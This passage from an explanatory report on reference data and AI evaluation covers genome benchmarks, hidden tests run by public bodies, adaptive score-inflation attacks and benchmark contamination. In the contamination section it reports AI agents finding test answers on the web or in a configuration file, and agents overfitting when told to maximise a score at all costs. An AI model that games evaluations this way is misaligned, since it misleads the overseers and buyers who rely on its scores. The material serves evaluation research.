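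Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*, report the second contest, held in 2020. Twenty teams made 64 submissions. By then HG002's truth file was public, so the organisers scored entries on his parents, HG003 and HG004, and released the parents' new files only after the deadline. They also compared the error rates:

error-rate ratio = (1 − F1 on the parents) / (1 − F1 on the son)

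A caller with an F1 of 0.999 on the son and 0.998 on the parents would have a ratio of 2, meaning it would make errors twice as often on the parents' genomes, whose new answers were not available to it. Most entries that used only the common short fragments had a ratio near 1, with a median of 1.06, but one reached 4.38. Ratios were generally higher for machine-learning methods that used longer fragments or several kinds of data, a group that included the best entries.

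Olson and colleagues think there was probably at least some over-fitting, but the ratio is only a rough measure of it because the quality of the DNA data differed between family members. One type of sequencing gave ratios below 1, perhaps because the parents' DNA had been read about 85 times and the son's only 47. The parents were not a properly hidden test, since they share many variants with their son and older truth files for the easier parts of their genomes were already public. The contest may therefore have understated the over-fitting.

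There is also evidence that training on one genome doesn't necessarily worsen results on another. *A multi-task convolutional deep neural network for variant calling* tested a caller named Clairvoyante on HG002. The version trained on HG001 had an F1 of 99.61 per cent, slightly better than the 99.52 per cent of the version trained on HG002 itself. The researchers credit HG001's more reliable truth file. Shared training data therefore doesn't automatically cause over-fitting, though it remains a risk to check for in each program.

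Contest scores can also fail to carry over to other laboratories. In *Comparison of three variant callers for human whole genome sequencing*, DeepVariant was again the most accurate program, but its F1 for single-letter variants was 0.981, compared with 0.999 in the first contest, which makes the gap from a perfect score nearly twenty times larger. The researchers had followed the instructions on the developers' websites, and they note that data filtering and settings strongly affect results. AI evaluation results similarly depend on the harness, the software used to run the test.

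### Harder regions and withheld genomes

The consortium responded mainly by making the reference harder. Its early truth files left out many repetitive stretches of DNA, because short fragments from such places could fit in several positions. Longer fragments later allowed it to add many of these stretches. When the organisers scored the 2016 winners' old results against the newer file, error rates for single-letter variants rose as much as tenfold, because the earlier scores had covered only the easier stretches. In *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022) found that one set of results had missed eight times as many variants as the previous file had revealed.

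Developers withhold some of the reference data from training. Google's *DeepVariant over the years* (2021) explains that the company never trains DeepVariant on chromosome 20 and uses that chromosome to compare versions. This is a better test than one on DNA used in training, but chromosome 20 is only about 2 per cent of the genome and may lack some of the difficulties found elsewhere.

Others withhold one person's whole genome from training. *Google Study Validates DNBSEQ*, from the sequencing-machine maker MGI Tech, describes a DeepVariant model trained on six of the seven genomes, with HG003 and chromosome 20 held out. It made 14,183 errors on HG003, compared with 15,481 for a model trained on another company's data. But the training set included HG003's son, HG002, who inherited half of his DNA from HG003. *A draft human pangenome reference* used a stricter method for a related program,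 testing on the Ashkenazi family with a model trained without any of its three members.

These precautions are voluntary, so buyers have to check for them. Sentieon's *2026Q2 Update Datasheet* (2026) advertises only 5,605 errors on HG002. It also describes a new model trained partly on the consortium's latest benchmark, which comes from HG002. A buyer should find out which parts of that genome the company kept out of training before using the error count to predict accuracy on patients' genomes.

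The latest benchmark covers nearly all of HG002's DNA, whereas the previous one excluded the sex chromosomes and 12 per cent of the rest. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, found no detectable errors in 99.4 per cent of their sequence. To see what a list of variants can miss, they examined an earlier reconstruction of the same genome and found 66,544 errors, fewer than half of them in the confident regions of a variant benchmark. Outside the most repetitive regions, the complete sequence and the previous benchmark had only 219 discrepancies where both gave answers, and nearly all were mistakes in the previous benchmark.

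The answer key for HG002 is now more complete and more accurate, but developers have studied his genome for a decade, so it is still not a new test case. The contest's organisers settled for his parents' genomes because producing truth files for another family would have taken a year or more. NIST plans to add people of more varied ancestry.

Even the DNA can change, because it comes from laboratory-grown cells, which mutate as they divide. The supply is finite, and Hansen and colleagues advise updating the benchmark if NIST ever makes a new batch.

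### Calculations with known answers

Statistics programs can get a simple sum badly wrong because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* offers data sets with certified results for checking such programs. Stata, which sells statistics software, shows one of these data sets, with 1,001 values that differ only in the last decimal place. Their mean is exactly 10,000,000.2 and their standard deviation is exactly 0.1.

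A common shortcut for computing the variance is to sum the squares of the values, subtract n times the square of the mean, and divide by n − 1. For these data, both terms in the subtraction are about 1.001 × 10¹⁷, and their difference should be 10. At that size, double-precision arithmetic can represent only multiples of 16, so the subtraction cannot give 10 and may give zero or even a negative number. A program that first subtracts the mean from every value avoids this problem and gets about eight digits right.

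Testers often express accuracy as the *log relative error*, where c is the program's answer and t is the certified one:

LRE = −log₁₀(|c − t| / |t|)

This is roughly the number of correct digits. A program that gave the standard deviation as 0.1000001 would have an LRE of 6.

Stata tests its own product and publishes the results, without a laboratory or certificate. Estima, which makes a rival program, does the same in *NIST Benchmark Results*. A company could withhold poor results, or cheat by writing special code for the published data. The arrangement is cheap, though, because the correct answers don't change. The mean of those 1,001 values is still 10,000,000.2, and NIST last modified the data sets in November 2003.

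TraCIM, a stricter European service, began by testing software for coordinate measuring machines, which touch a manufactured part at many points and then fit a shape, such as a cylinder, to the readings. *Trusting complex software*, published by EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, explains that TraCIM uses data sets in place of the usual certified reference object.

To test software through TraCIM, a customer orders a test and downloads a data set. The customer's software fits a shape to the data and sends its answer to the server, which returns a pass or a fail. *Validation of SI-based digital data of measurement using the TraCIM system* (Hutzschenreuter, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains that the server can take the data from a store or generate them on the spot. TraCIM's rules require a clear mathematical description of the task, with one correct result, and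 three independent programs to check the reference data. Between 2015 and 2021, users from 21 countries obtained more than 90 certificates from the service at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute.

A tester can make new problems for this kind of software by starting from the answer. Suppose the task is to find the straight line that best fits some points. The tester picks the line y = 2x + 1, takes its points at x = −1, 0 and 1, and moves them vertically by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. These shifts add up to zero and do not tilt the line, so the least-squares answer is still exactly y = 2x + 1. The tester can make as many problems as needed by changing the line and the shifts.

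Because new test data are so easy to produce, a company can use the service while it is still developing a product. EURAMET's *Validating 3D measurement software* reports that the software firm Technodigit uses TraCIM to check its components continually. If the service reused a single data set, developers who checked this often would gradually tune their software to it.

### Which AI abilities could have such references

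Most of the differences between these schemes come from whether a correct answer exists independently of the test and whether the public body can generate new items at will. AI abilities also vary in both respects.

| What the test measures | Independent correct answer? | New items at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Statistics and shape fitting | Yes | Yes, though NIST's statistical data sets are fixed |
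| Genome reading | Yes, but experts know it imperfectly | No |
| AI: arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| AI: code with checkable output | Yes, if the task is well specified | New inputs easily, new problems less so |
| AI: exploiting a software flaw | Yes | New secrets easily, new flaws less so |
| AI: harmlessness | Usually no | Yes, but without answers |
| AI: judgement | Rarely | Yes, but mostly without answers |

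Arithmetic is the easiest case. There are more than 10²³ ways to pair two twelve-digit numbers, so a server could generate different multiplication problems for every evaluator and check the answers instantly. Each test would be a random draw from a defined set of possible questions, which most benchmarks lack. A public body could draw 10,000 questions as easily as 500. For a model that scores 80 per cent, this would narrow the 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.5 percentage points either way to 0.8.

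But a developer could train a model on millions of problems from the same generator. This would be acceptable for encryption, where the buyer only wants a program that handles every possible input. Few people, however, buy an AI model to multiply twelve-digit numbers. If buyers take the score as a sign of wider mathematical ability, such training can make it misleading even though no question appears twice. Generated items prevent a model from memorising answers, but a certifier would still have to check whether the score predicts performance on other work.

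For code, the tester can run the model's program on new inputs and compare the outputs with those of a slow but trusted program. This would expose a model that had memorised a list of outputs, but a model that had memorised a working solution would still pass. To detect memorised solutions, someone has to write new problems, or check problems that a language model has written.

Tests of hacking have the same weakness. A tester can place a random string on the target computer where only a successful attacker could read it, and change the string before every run. This makes memorized strings useless, but a model can still succeed if it has memorized how to break into that particular program. Testers can plant flaws in new programs, though these may be easier to find than the flaws programmers introduce by accident.

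Harmlessness is difficult for the opposite reason. A language model could write thousands of risky-sounding requests in an hour, but no calculation gives the right response to each. Whether it is harmful to explain how a poison works depends on how detailed the explanation is, who is asking and the judge's values. A public body could have a panel label the requests, and its certificate would state how often a model agreed with the panel. That agreement rate is a legitimate measurand, defined by its procedure like Rockwell hardness, but the panel would have to label every new request.

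Some harms leave a trace that software can check. An evaluator could put an invented card number in an agent's files, give the agent an ordinary office task and search its outgoing messages for the number. The evaluator could change both the number and the task each time. The test would cover only one kind of leak, and a simple search would miss the number if the agent spelled it out in words.

A few kinds of judgement can also be checked against answers that arrive later. A forecast of next month's inflation, for example, can be compared with the actual figure, which no model can have learned in advance. However, the tester has to wait for the result and needs many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

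Metrology institutes have begun to build references for AI in medicine. PTB is developing TraCIM tests for AI-based software in medicine and manufacturing. A European project described by EURAMET produced 16,900 simulated heart traces, divided equally among eight groups, one healthy and seven with disease. The simulation determines the correct diagnosis, so no panel of cardiologists has to label the traces, and the same method could produce more if developers had trained on the first set. Each type of software still needs to be checked to see whether it handles simulated traces as it handles real ones.

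When good test items can come only from real people, as with genomes, a public body can't quickly replace the ones developers have learned. It can keep the items secret instead, as NIST does in its face recognition tests.

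## Hidden tests run by a public body

A *sequestered test* is a test whose items never leave the body that runs it. Developers send in their systems, and the public body runs the test and reports the scores. NIST has tested face recognition software this way for more than twenty years, and in July 2026 it opened a similar programme for AI models. Secrecy keeps the items out of developers' training data, but developers can still learn a little about the hidden answers from each score.

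### Face recognition

NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000, following a US military programme that compared research systems in the 1990s. At first it ran a round of tests every few years, but since 2017 it has tested continuously. In 2023 it moved tasks such as estimating a person's age into a separate evaluation.

A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which is hard to read and reveals little about how it works. NIST runs the program on its own computers with photographs that the developer never sees, including visa pictures, police mugshots and images from border crossings. NIST also runs a hidden test of software that detects sabotaged AI models. It runs each entry in a virtual machine with no network connection, so the entry cannot send data out.

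In the simplest face test, the program compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. NIST sets a threshold at which the program wrongly matches, for example, one in a million pairs of strangers, then reports how often the program fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST runs every program on the same photographs and the same kind of computer, so differences between evaluators' harnesses cannot affect the ranking.

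NIST's 2018 test of searching for a face in a large collection used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, which would be more than most private evaluators could assemble. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. A 2019 report covered 189 programs from 99 developers, and many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. Few buyers could have discovered this themselves, because such errors are rare and measuring them takes many photographs of people in each group.

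Vendors advertise their NIST rankings, and government agencies consult them when buying. Since 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use face recognition only if NIST has tested the software and found at least 98 per cent true positives on a relevant set of photographs, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The 98 per cent threshold is incomplete without a limit on false positives, because a program can always find more true matches by accepting more false ones.

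### NIST's test for AI models

The new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), relies on two kinds of volunteer, according to the road map from NIST (2026). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do on their problem. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. A hospital, for instance, could find out which model reads its scans best without building its own test.

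AITE opened with three image-analysis tests and results for one model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls Example Model 1. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the model as open-source and from autumn 2025. A lower score is better on all three tests.

| Test | The model's task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Give the probabilities that a plot shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
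| Genome variants | Decide whether all the listed variants in an image are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and physicists now tune them largely by hand. If the squared error is averaged over the three probabilities, as is usual, Example Model 1 did worse than a model that always answered "one third each", which would score 0.22 or better. On the genome test it also did worse than coin flips, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. The detection cost is a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms, so readers need the weights to interpret it. Its interval is wide for 3,000 trials, perhaps because few of the clips show an emergency.

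These results are more useful for showing the reporting format than for learning about AI. Each result has a stated uncertainty, which many private leaderboards omit. In mid-August 2026 the results page still listed only this model, although testing of outside models was due to begin that month.

NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept a "very limited number" of new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will add a small number in the second, mainly to widen the variety, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, the service will grow continuously, with the aim of eventually becoming fully automated and offering hundreds of tests. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much good they are likely to do. Models will wait in a single first-come, first-served queue.

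NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that a model's results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. NIST will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive but not secret material. It must also trust data providers to keep their own copies private. A provider that has already tried its questions on a commercial chatbot may have unknowingly given them to the chatbot's developer.

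Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as part of the Trump administration's policy of testing models through voluntary submission. In May 2026, the Commerce Department had also announced renegotiated agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AITE's first three tasks test narrow skills, so a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would learn more from CAISI's tests.

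### Medical images held back for regulators

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US collection of X-rays and other scans, set up in 2020 with federal money and hosted at the University of Chicago. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80 per cent of the images are open to anyone and the other 20 per cent stay hidden for testing. The split is stratified to balance patients' demographic characteristics, so that both parts represent the whole collection. An algorithm that does well on the open images but badly on the hidden ones has therefore probably learned peculiarities of the open ones.

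Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* describes how a test would work. A developer submits a finished algorithm for a particular clinical task and group of patients. MIDRC draws a suitable sample from the hidden images and runs the algorithm on it in an isolated computing environment. The results go to the developer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the product may be sold. MIDRC (2023) promotes the hidden collection as a way to make validation for the FDA easier.

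MIDRC can draw a new sample of images for each test, so two developers may be tested on different images, and each learns little about the next sample from its own score. This makes scores somewhat less comparable, since one sample may happen to be harder than another.

### Hiding the model as well as the test

Developers of large AI models may be unwilling to send their weights to a government laboratory, because anyone who copied the weights would have the product. Instead, the evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them.

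In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that must stay private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must remain confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practice.

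OpenMined's software has since passed a practical trial. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe how Google let outsiders test a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts and could not see the weights, while Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic and the UK institute had run an earlier trial in 2024 using only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

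The enclave removes much of the conflict between protecting a test and protecting a model. Some trust is still necessary, particularly because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. The evaluator also needs evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. And an enclave can't stop the score from revealing information, because the score has to be released for the test to be useful.

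### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. A developer submits a program that answers at random but always gives the same answer to the same item. Its score will be close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If it scores 52, its answers match the hidden ones slightly more often than chance would predict. The developer submits many such programs, keeps those that score above 50 and combines them by majority vote. The slight agreements add up while the errors tend to cancel, so the combined program scores well on this test but no better than chance on any other.

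Blum and Hardt (2015) call this the boosting attack in *The Ladder*. They prove that an attacker who makes k submissions to a test of n items can use it to inflate a score by an amount that grows as √(k/n). The attacker does not need to see the items, because a program can calculate a random-looking answer from any text or image it receives.

To estimate how many submissions a test can bear, one needs the constant in front of that square root. Each program that scores above 50 per cent is right on a given item with a probability of about ½ + 0.4/√n. A majority vote of k/2 such programs is then right about ½ + 0.225 × √(k/n) of the time, as long as k is well below n. Solving for k gives the number of submissions that inflate a score by b:

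k ≈ 20 × n × b²

With 1,000 items, inflating the score by 5 points takes 20 × 1,000 × 0.05², or 50, submissions. Inflating it by 10 points takes about 200. The simple formula is no longer accurate by 1,000 submissions, but a fuller calculation gives a score of about 71 per cent. The best of 1,000 random programs would score only about 55 per cent.

The damage comes from *adaptive reuse*, or choosing later submissions based on earlier scores. If developers fixed all their models beforehand, the chance that any of k scores on a test of n items was wrong by more than ε would be at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). A 1,000-item test could therefore score about 12 million models with 95 per cent confidence that every score was within 10 points of its true value. An attacker who submits adaptively can produce a 10-point error on the same test after about 200 submissions.

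This can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The data were pure noise, with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out test records and 10,000 random attributes per record. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the best 500. It appeared more than 63 per cent accurate on the held-out records, although its true accuracy could only be 50 per cent.

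NIST's face recognition test is well protected by comparison. It uses millions of photographs, and a developer can normally submit a new program only about once every four months. At that rate, 50 submissions would take a developer more than 16 years.

### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout for reusing a hidden test safely. It needs a second set of similar items that the developer can study freely. When a developer submits a model, the method compares its scores on the open and hidden sets. If the scores are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), the developer gets back only the open score, which it already knew. If the gap is larger, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The test closes after a fixed number of these noisy answers. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false score of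 63 per cent.

The number of safe queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal a gap between open and hidden scores. This condition is hard to meet in AI evaluation because developers often train on open questions. Many models would therefore do better on the open set than on the hidden one, and each gap would use up some of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, needs no open set. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score can improve by, say, 2 points only a limited number of times, so the developer learns little however often it submits. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. The Ladder also withstood the boosting attack in a simulation with 4,000 labels, but its mathematical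 guarantee is too loose for a small test. For 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of more than 35 points even with the best choice of margin.

An organiser can release even less information. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told AI research agents only whether each new model beat the previous best. The agents built models at least as good as those they built with full scores. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the seventh record score is within 4.7 points of the model's true score at 95 per cent confidence. The same formula gives 10.5 points for 1,000 items. An error of that size would be unacceptable for most certificates, but where it is acceptable, a 1,000-item test could withstand 50 submissions even from a determined attacker.

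These methods suit contests better than certification. A contest needs an accurate score only for the leader, but a buyer or regulator wants one for every model, including those that set no record. A public body could give exact scores to the regulator in confidence and tell the developer only whether it passed. AITE instead publishes its genome result to four decimal places. Rounding to the nearest point would not help much on a test of that size, since the boosting attack still works when the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√n. The risk is small for now because AITE has so few submissions.

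### Why older tests wore out slowly

In practice, developers have overfitted to tests much less than the theory allows. Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for years and in thousands of papers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that Recht and colleagues later tested the same models on newly collected photographs and found that they ranked in nearly the same order. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and hidden scores in about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and also found little overfitting.

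Blum and Hardt examined one Kaggle contest in which two hundred teams made 1,785 usable submissions to a leaderboard based on 3,600 items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a coordinated attack with that many submissions could have added about 15 points. The actual differences between public and hidden scores were small enough to be explained by chance.

Several things seem to have protected these tests. One, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models differ on only 50 of 1,000 items, luck can hardly move the gap between their scores by more than a point or two. Good methods are also simple to describe. Bertran and colleagues had one agent develop a model using test scores, then gave a fresh agent a summary of at most 32 tokens and no access to the scores. The second agent largely matched the first,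 so the first agent's success could not have depended on much detailed knowledge of the test. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), having many possible answers also helps, because a random guess is then less often right.

A public body should not rely on this record. First, it concerns rankings, while a certificate states a value. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that absolute accuracy shifted on the new photographs. Second, the older tests were large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts their typical size at 10,000 items or more, whereas GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If those were yes-or-no questions, ten submissions would be enough to add 5 points to a score.

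Modern benchmarks also report many scores. On a leaderboard with a single score, developers learn something only from a new record. If there are separate scores for law, medicine and coding, a model can be the best under one weighting of the subjects and mediocre under another, so many more submissions count as records and give developers information. Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of subjects, the necessary test size grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of subjects is proportional to log k, the test size has to grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would double the first requirement and multiply the second by ten.

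Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with random programs that sent each question to one of two models. When the leaderboard showed only each new best overall score, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49 per cent of trials. When it also showed results by subject for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten in every subject, this happened in 95 per cent of trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, which no public body would allow. They also leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, AITE hopes to offer hundreds of tests, and regulators will want results by subject, language and demographic group.

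Overfitting also depends on motive. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted little when told to try a range of approaches. When the agents could see the test data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, their scores were more than 10 per cent better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A developer whose licence depends on a score has a stronger incentive to raise it than most Kaggle contestants have.

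### What secrecy costs

When a test is hidden, outsiders cannot check its questions for mistakes. Reviewers found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read its questions. Similar errors in a hidden test might stay in the answer key for years, and a developer who suspected one would have little evidence. A public body can reduce this risk by letting outside experts check the questions in confidence and by publishing questions once it retires them.

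A public body could also be open about its methods. The prompts have to be secret, but it could publish the rules for choosing and scoring them. Governments are not always this open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

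Developers must hand over a model or grant access to it. A face recognition company risks little by sending a compiled program, but an AI company risks far more by sending weights. As long as testing is voluntary, it can decline, especially if it expects a poor result. Results that cover only volunteers may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

The public body also becomes a bottleneck, because nobody else can run the test. Cryptographic modules wait in a long queue for review because every product needs the same small office, and it is doubtful that public bodies have the capacity to take on more. AITE's first-come, first-served rule is fair to developers, but a regulator would probably want the most capable models tested first.

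The main drawback of a hidden test for private evaluators is that it bypasses them. The public body measures the model directly, so its score does not show whether a private firm's own harness works. The firm could check its harness against the hidden items only if the public body let it run them under licence, perhaps in an enclave that returned only a score. It could then start with a frozen reference model, as it would with a published test.

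Licensing firms to run the test would shorten the queue but make its scores unreliable sooner. If 20 firms each tested ten versions of one developer's model, the developer would have 200 scores, enough in the worst case to inflate its score by 10 points on a 1,000-item test. The public body would therefore have to count each developer's submissions across all firms and base the limit on the number of items in the test.

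## Test answers in training data

NIST sells reference steels with certificates that list how much carbon, manganese and other elements they contain. Publishing these figures does not change the composition of the steel that a laboratory tests next week. Publishing an AI test, by contrast, can change the models that developers train afterwards, because those models may learn the answers. This is a problem for the new models that evaluators are paid to test, but not for frozen reference models.

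### How models come across the answers

Developers' web crawlers can copy a benchmark from the site where its makers posted it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes less direct routes, such as blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions, and question-and-answer datasets that developers use to fine-tune models. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed. In many coding tests, for example, a model must fix an old bug in public software, and the programmers' fix has been public for years.

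Developers can delete documents that share long strings of words with a test question, but this misses translations and paraphrases. A question about a baker with 12 trays of 8 rolls might survive as a Spanish question about a gardener with 12 rows of 8 bulbs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same meaning as test questions. They then trained models on such items. Scores rose even on other questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the gain could match or exceed the gain from exact copies.

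Test material can also reach a new model through text written by an older one. If the older model had memorised a test, its text may contain the questions or fragments of the solutions, and a developer may train the new model on that text without ever having handled the benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists such text among the material that can remain after developers remove exact copies of a test.

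Agents with internet access can find answers during the test, even when the test is newer than the model. The data company Scale AI caught models doing this with search tools, according to NIST. When NIST searched the records of its own evaluations in 2025, it found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a Cybench hacking task with help from the web, and one of the older o3 doing so. Agents had also found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

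Lookups are more common with tests that have circulated for years. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six sets of medical questions. For 24 per cent of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across a page with the answer. It got about 96 per cent of those questions right, and about 85 per cent of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the lookups added nearly 3 percentage points to its score. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues reported was 4 per cent, on a different set.

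### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions on a test, and would answer a fraction p correctly if it had memorised none. It gets all the memorised questions right, along with a fraction p of the others, so its score is

c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

If a model's true accuracy is 60 per cent and it has memorised 20 per cent of the questions, it scores 68 per cent (0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40).

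On a 500-question test, a certificate that used the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval would read 68 ± 4.1. The true value of 60 is well outside that interval. With 50,000 questions, the certificate would read 68 ± 0.4 and would still be 8 points too high.

An evaluator who knew c could correct the bias with p = (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and p is the true accuracy, but evaluators hardly ever know c. If they know only that c is between 0 and 20 per cent, a score of 68 per cent could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 60 to 68 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

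Weak models gain the most when test answers leak. Memorising the answers to 20 per cent of the questions adds 14 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 30 per cent, but only 2 points if the true accuracy is 90 per cent. If every model had memorised the same share, their scores would all be too high and too close together, but still in the right order. If some models memorised more than others, the order can change, as when the model that scores 68 in the example beats a model that had memorised none of the answers and has a true accuracy of 65 per cent.

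The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. If the model would have answered 90 per cent of the leaked questions correctly without the leak, a 20 per cent leak adds only 2 points. But the formula also leaves out any help the leak gives with the other questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that it does help.

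### Detecting contamination

A developer can search its training data for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. The search misses paraphrases and can produce false positives. For example, if a reading test uses a Wikipedia passage, the search will find the passage even if the questions were never in the data. Outsiders can rarely run the search, because most developers keep their training data private.

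Benchmark makers can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. A model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on text containing it. But people can copy the questions without the string, so a model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the answers. A model that can complete it may have been trained only on a web page that discussed the string, not on the benchmark itself.

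Some methods check for leaks using the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text from their training, so an unusually high probability for the test's wording suggests a leak. But simply worded questions are easy to predict even without a leak, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The order of the questions gives a cleaner comparison. A model that was not trained on the test should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. An evaluator can compare the published order with 99 random shuffles. If the model assigns the published order the highest probability, there was only a 1 in 100 chance of that happening without a leak. This check will probably miss a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the training data contained them one at a time on scattered web pages. It also can't show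 which questions leaked.

Evaluators can also let a model keep writing after it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such an experiment with four base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question. After answering, some models wrote out other questions from the test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a misspelling ("examble") in a programming problem.

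Such a strict rule should produce few false alarms, but it produced some on WinoGrande, a set of sentence puzzles. The puzzles come in near-identical pairs, so a model can produce the second by slightly altering the first. All four models had matches on 12 to 15 per cent of WinoGrande. The rule also misses anything a model has memorised but does not recite.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on the published questions with its scores on equivalent ones it cannot have seen. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked how well this works with reworded questions. They used results from 74 models that other researchers had trained in known ways, most of them on leaked test questions. In one group of eight, training on the original questions raised scores on the original wording by an average of 19 points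 relative to the reworded versions. The method flagged six of the eight, and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate practice questions.

The method missed all eight models that had trained on the paraphrases, though a further comparison with newly written questions revealed the leak. Rewording can also change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator would have mistaken that drop for contamination in every model.

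No method for detecting leaked tests is consistently reliable across types of leak, stages of training and levels of access to the model, according to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). A certificate would need proof that a test has not leaked, which evaluators can rarely provide, although they can sometimes prove that a leak has occurred.

### From GSM1k to the models of 2026

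The best-known comparison with fresh questions concerns GSM8K, the school maths test that government institutes used in their first joint exercise. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 matching problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

The researchers took care to make the two sets equally difficult. They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models that were too old to have seen GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

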